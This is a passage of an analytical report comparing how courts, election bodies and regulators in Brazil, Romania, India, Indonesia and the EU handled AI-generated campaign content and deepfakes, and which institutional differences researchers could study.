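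*Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* (Bortolon, 2026) reported in August that TikTok videos of AI-generated voters announcing their choice for president had drawn 7.4 million views. The TSE's ban explicitly covers fictitious people, so the videos tested the court's ability to enforce the ban more than its legal power to act.

Platforms also left irregular political adverts online on the day of the first round, Melo (2026) reported in *Plataformas mantêm anúncios e recomendações políticas irregulares no dia da votação*. Some were scams that imitated the TSE and told people they could vote over the internet, which might have led anyone who believed them to stay at home. Technical faults on social media hid campaign material for a time, according to Capoccia.

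Even a court with wide powers can give a losing candidate grounds to contest a result. The main dispute after the runoff was over a judge's order to extend voting hours, not AI. On voting day, the Supreme Court judge Cristiano Zanin kept polling stations open for two extra hours because of transport problems in several large cities. Flávio Bolsonaro called the extension unacceptable and demanded an annulment, although his own campaign had asked for more time because of heavy rain. Capoccia cites lawyers who thought the order had no legal basis, but judges on both courts ruled out annulling the vote.

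### Protecting voters and restricting speech

Supporters of Brazil's approach point to January 2023, when people who believed false claims of electoral fraud stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. They argue that waiting for ordinary litigation would leave a fabricated recording online until after the vote. Artigo 19 (2026), the Brazilian branch of a free-speech organisation, also welcomed one part of the rules, a ban on paying people to post political content on their own accounts, and noted that spontaneous opinions remain legal.

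The TSE has sometimes been careful, too. In August 2026 it upheld only a partial injunction against an AI attack advert. The judges said that political criticism can be exaggerated or rhetorical, but a claim that a candidate did something specific needs some basis in fact.

Critics object that the same judges write the rules, interpret them and punish people who break them. Platforms risk liability if they leave up an illegal post but usually lose little by deleting a legal one, so they have a reason to remove anything doubtful. The chatbot rule also prevents adults from getting advice they have asked for.

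Brazil's Supreme Court imposed the most drastic restriction, blocking X nationwide from 30 August to 8 October 2024, which included the first round of the local elections. The company had refused to suspend certain accounts and had no legal representative in the country. Defenders saw the block as the only way to make a foreign company obey the law. But it kept millions of people who had broken no rule off the platform, and it had little to do with how many of their posts were false.

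Removing a particular fabricated recording, with reasons given and a right of appeal, is much easier to justify than blocking a platform or banning labelled AI content. Brazil has done all three, so "strong court" is too broad a description for comparing it with other countries. A drop in the number of fakes would not show that a rule was worth having if people also stopped publishing legitimate criticism.

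### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the president declassified intelligence reports about the campaign, and on 6 December the court annulled the election. The runoff was two days away, and Romanians abroad had started voting.

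The intelligence reports described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks, and organisers who gave instructions on Telegram. They also alleged that one man had paid about $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu, and that TikTok had not treated his videos as election material, which gave him an advantage over candidates who labelled theirs. The agencies suggested that a state was involved and compared the methods with Russian operations, but the public documents contained little direct proof. Romanian journalists at Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu.

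AI played a small part in the case. The court mentioned the opaque use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", but it didn't identify any deepfakes or estimate how many votes AI had changed. Its other main ground was undeclared campaign finance. The case is much better evidence about hidden sponsorship and TikTok's recommendations than about AI-made content.

Supporters of the annulment argue that a candidate who hides his funding denies his rivals a fair contest. Opponents, including US vice-president JD Vance, objected that a court had overruled millions of voters on thin intelligence. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, accepted that online campaigning could justify an annulment in exceptional cases, but said courts should not rely on classified intelligence alone. Romanian authorities then barred Georgescu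 from the repeat election, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won in May 2025.

Romania belongs among the vulnerable cases because its authorities could cancel an election but apparently had no effective way to stop the campaign while it was under way. It also has low trust in news and a public broadcaster with a small audience. The narrow margin mattered too, since only about 2,700 votes separated the second-placed candidate, who qualified for the runoff, from the third. EU platform law already applied to TikTok, but the European Commission did not open formal proceedings over TikTok's handling of the election until 17 December, eleven days after the annulment.

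### India's advisories and tipline

India's Election Commission has broad constitutional authority over elections, but its code of conduct for parties is not a statute. On 6 May 2024, after two of the seven voting phases, it told parties to remove deepfakes from their accounts within three hours of learning about them. In January 2025, it asked for labels on AI campaign material. That October, before a state election in Bihar, it specified that the label should cover at least a tenth of the picture.

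Whether three hours is fast depends on when the clock starts. Suppose half of a video's remaining views come in every 12 hours. The share of its views still to come after *t* hours is

2^(−*t*/12).

Removing a video three hours after publication would prevent 84% of its views. If the party finds out only after a day and then takes three hours to remove it, removal would prevent about 21%. The real figures will vary by video, and copies in private groups may remain after the party deletes its own post.

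The commission did act against the ruling party, the BJP. In April 2024, it ordered X to take down posts by politicians from several parties, including the BJP, and X complied but objected publicly. The commission was slower to act on an animated video, posted by the BJP's Karnataka branch on 4 May, that portrayed Muslims as taking benefits from other groups. On 5 May, state officials asked X to remove the video. It was still online on 7 May, the last day of voting in Karnataka, when the national commission intervened.

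Critics also noted that when Narendra Modi called Muslims "infiltrators" in a speech, the commission sent its notice to the BJP's president instead of to Modi. It handled a complaint about the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi the same way, so it was lenient towards the leaders of both parties. The appointment process is a clearer reason for concern. Under a December 2023 law, the prime minister, a minister he chooses and the leader of the opposition select the commissioners, so the government has two of the three votes. The arrests of opposition party members over the doctored Amit Shah video add to the impression of biased enforcement, but the police made them, not the commission.

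To judge whether the commission was biased, researchers would need all the complaints, including those it rejected, and the time it took to decide each one. A few famous cases aren't enough, because journalists are more likely to report an apparent injustice than a routine removal.

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit can reach WhatsApp users more directly than the commission can, though it has no power to remove content. An alliance of Indian fact-checkers opened it in March 2024 with support from Meta, WhatsApp's owner. People could send in suspicious audio and video in English, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu, which cover a large share of Indians but leave out many others. The staff checked the clips with detection software, consulted forensic specialists about difficult ones and sent back their assessment.

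### Indonesia's gap in the rules

In Indonesia, the General Elections Commission (KPU) writes campaign rules, the supervisory agency Bawaslu investigates violations, a separate council judges officials' ethics, and the Constitutional Court rules on disputed results. At the time of the February 2024 election, the KPU's campaign rules had no specific provision on AI, and the communications ministry's circular on AI ethics was not binding.

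Bawaslu could act on insults or incitement and ask for the removal of illegal posts. It had no clear basis for acting against Prabowo's cartoon avatar or the labelled Suharto video, since neither broke a rule on AI. Campaigns had to register their official social media accounts, but supporters could post from their own.

Doubts about impartiality centred instead on the candidacy of President Joko Widodo's 36-year-old son. In October 2023, the Constitutional Court changed the age rule for candidates in a way that let him become Prabowo's running mate. An ethics panel removed the chief justice, the son's uncle by marriage, from that post for his part in the decision. The ethics council for election officials later reprimanded the KPU's leaders over the son's registration, but he stayed on the ballot.

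In January 2025, nearly a year after the presidential election, Indonesia's Constitutional Court ruled that campaign images of candidates must be recent and not excessively manipulated with AI. The word "excessively" is open to interpretation, but future campaigns may still find it risky to use AI-generated cartoons of a candidate, like the chubby-cheeked images of former general Prabowo Subianto.

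### EU law and private messages

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The platforms choose many of the measures themselves, whereas in Brazil a judge can order them to delete a particular post.

The EU's duty to label deepfakes comes from a separate law, the AI Act, and started to apply only in August 2026, so it can't explain why the Turing researchers found so few viral fakes in 2024. The duty applies to people and organisations that use AI professionally, so a voter who makes a deepfake for the family chat doesn't have to label it. The requirements are lighter for obvious satire and fiction.

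The Digital Services Act mostly does not cover private messages either, though it can cover public channels. In January 2026 the Commission added WhatsApp's channels, but not its private chats, to the services with the strictest duties.

Brazil and the EU therefore have a similar gap in their law, but it is likely to matter more in Brazil because more people get news through WhatsApp there. A country that copied European law exactly could still get less protection from it if its voters received more of their political content in private chats. Closing the gap would require authorities to enforce labels inside encrypted conversations, which they can't do without relying on informants or weakening everyone's privacy.

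### Which differences could be moderators

Researchers could use some of these institutional differences as moderators, but the evidence for them varies.

| Characteristic | What is well documented | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal power | Statutes, court rules and available penalties | How often authorities use each power |
| Speed | Dates of rules and of prominent decisions | Times for a full sample of complaints, and views before removal |
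| Impartiality | Who appoints judges and commissioners | Outcomes of comparable complaints against each side |
| Reach | Legal exemptions for private messages | How much deceptive material circulates in private chats |

Each country's legal powers and formal exemptions are documented well enough to record. So are appointment rules, but they are only a proxy for impartiality, as the mixed majority in the Bolsonaro avatar case illustrates. Response speed would be fairly easy to measure if authorities published the dates of complaints, decisions and removals in a form researchers could use.

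Documenting a difference between countries doesn't show that it changed the effect of AI content. If we classify each country as strong or weak on these four characteristics, there are 16 possible combinations. Brazil, Romania, India and Indonesia can cover at most four of them, and these countries also differ in parties, news media, election years and the software available to forgers.

Countries may also adopt strict rules because they have already had serious trouble. Brazil's court dealt with bulk WhatsApp messaging in the 2018 campaign and false fraud claims in 2022 before it wrote its AI rules. If Brazil then has more deepfakes than a country without such rules, that doesn't mean the rules failed. And if few deepfakes appear during an election, researchers can't tell from that election alone whether the authorities deterred forgers or few people planned to deceive anyone.

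The European evidence has the same weakness. The Digital Services Act covered the EU and French elections of 2024 but not the British one, and the main platform duties in the UK's Online Safety Act took effect only in 2025. The Turing researchers reached the same conclusion about all three elections. The comparison therefore gives little reason to credit EU law with the result, though it doesn't prove that the law had no effect, since platforms may apply similar policies in neighbouring countries.
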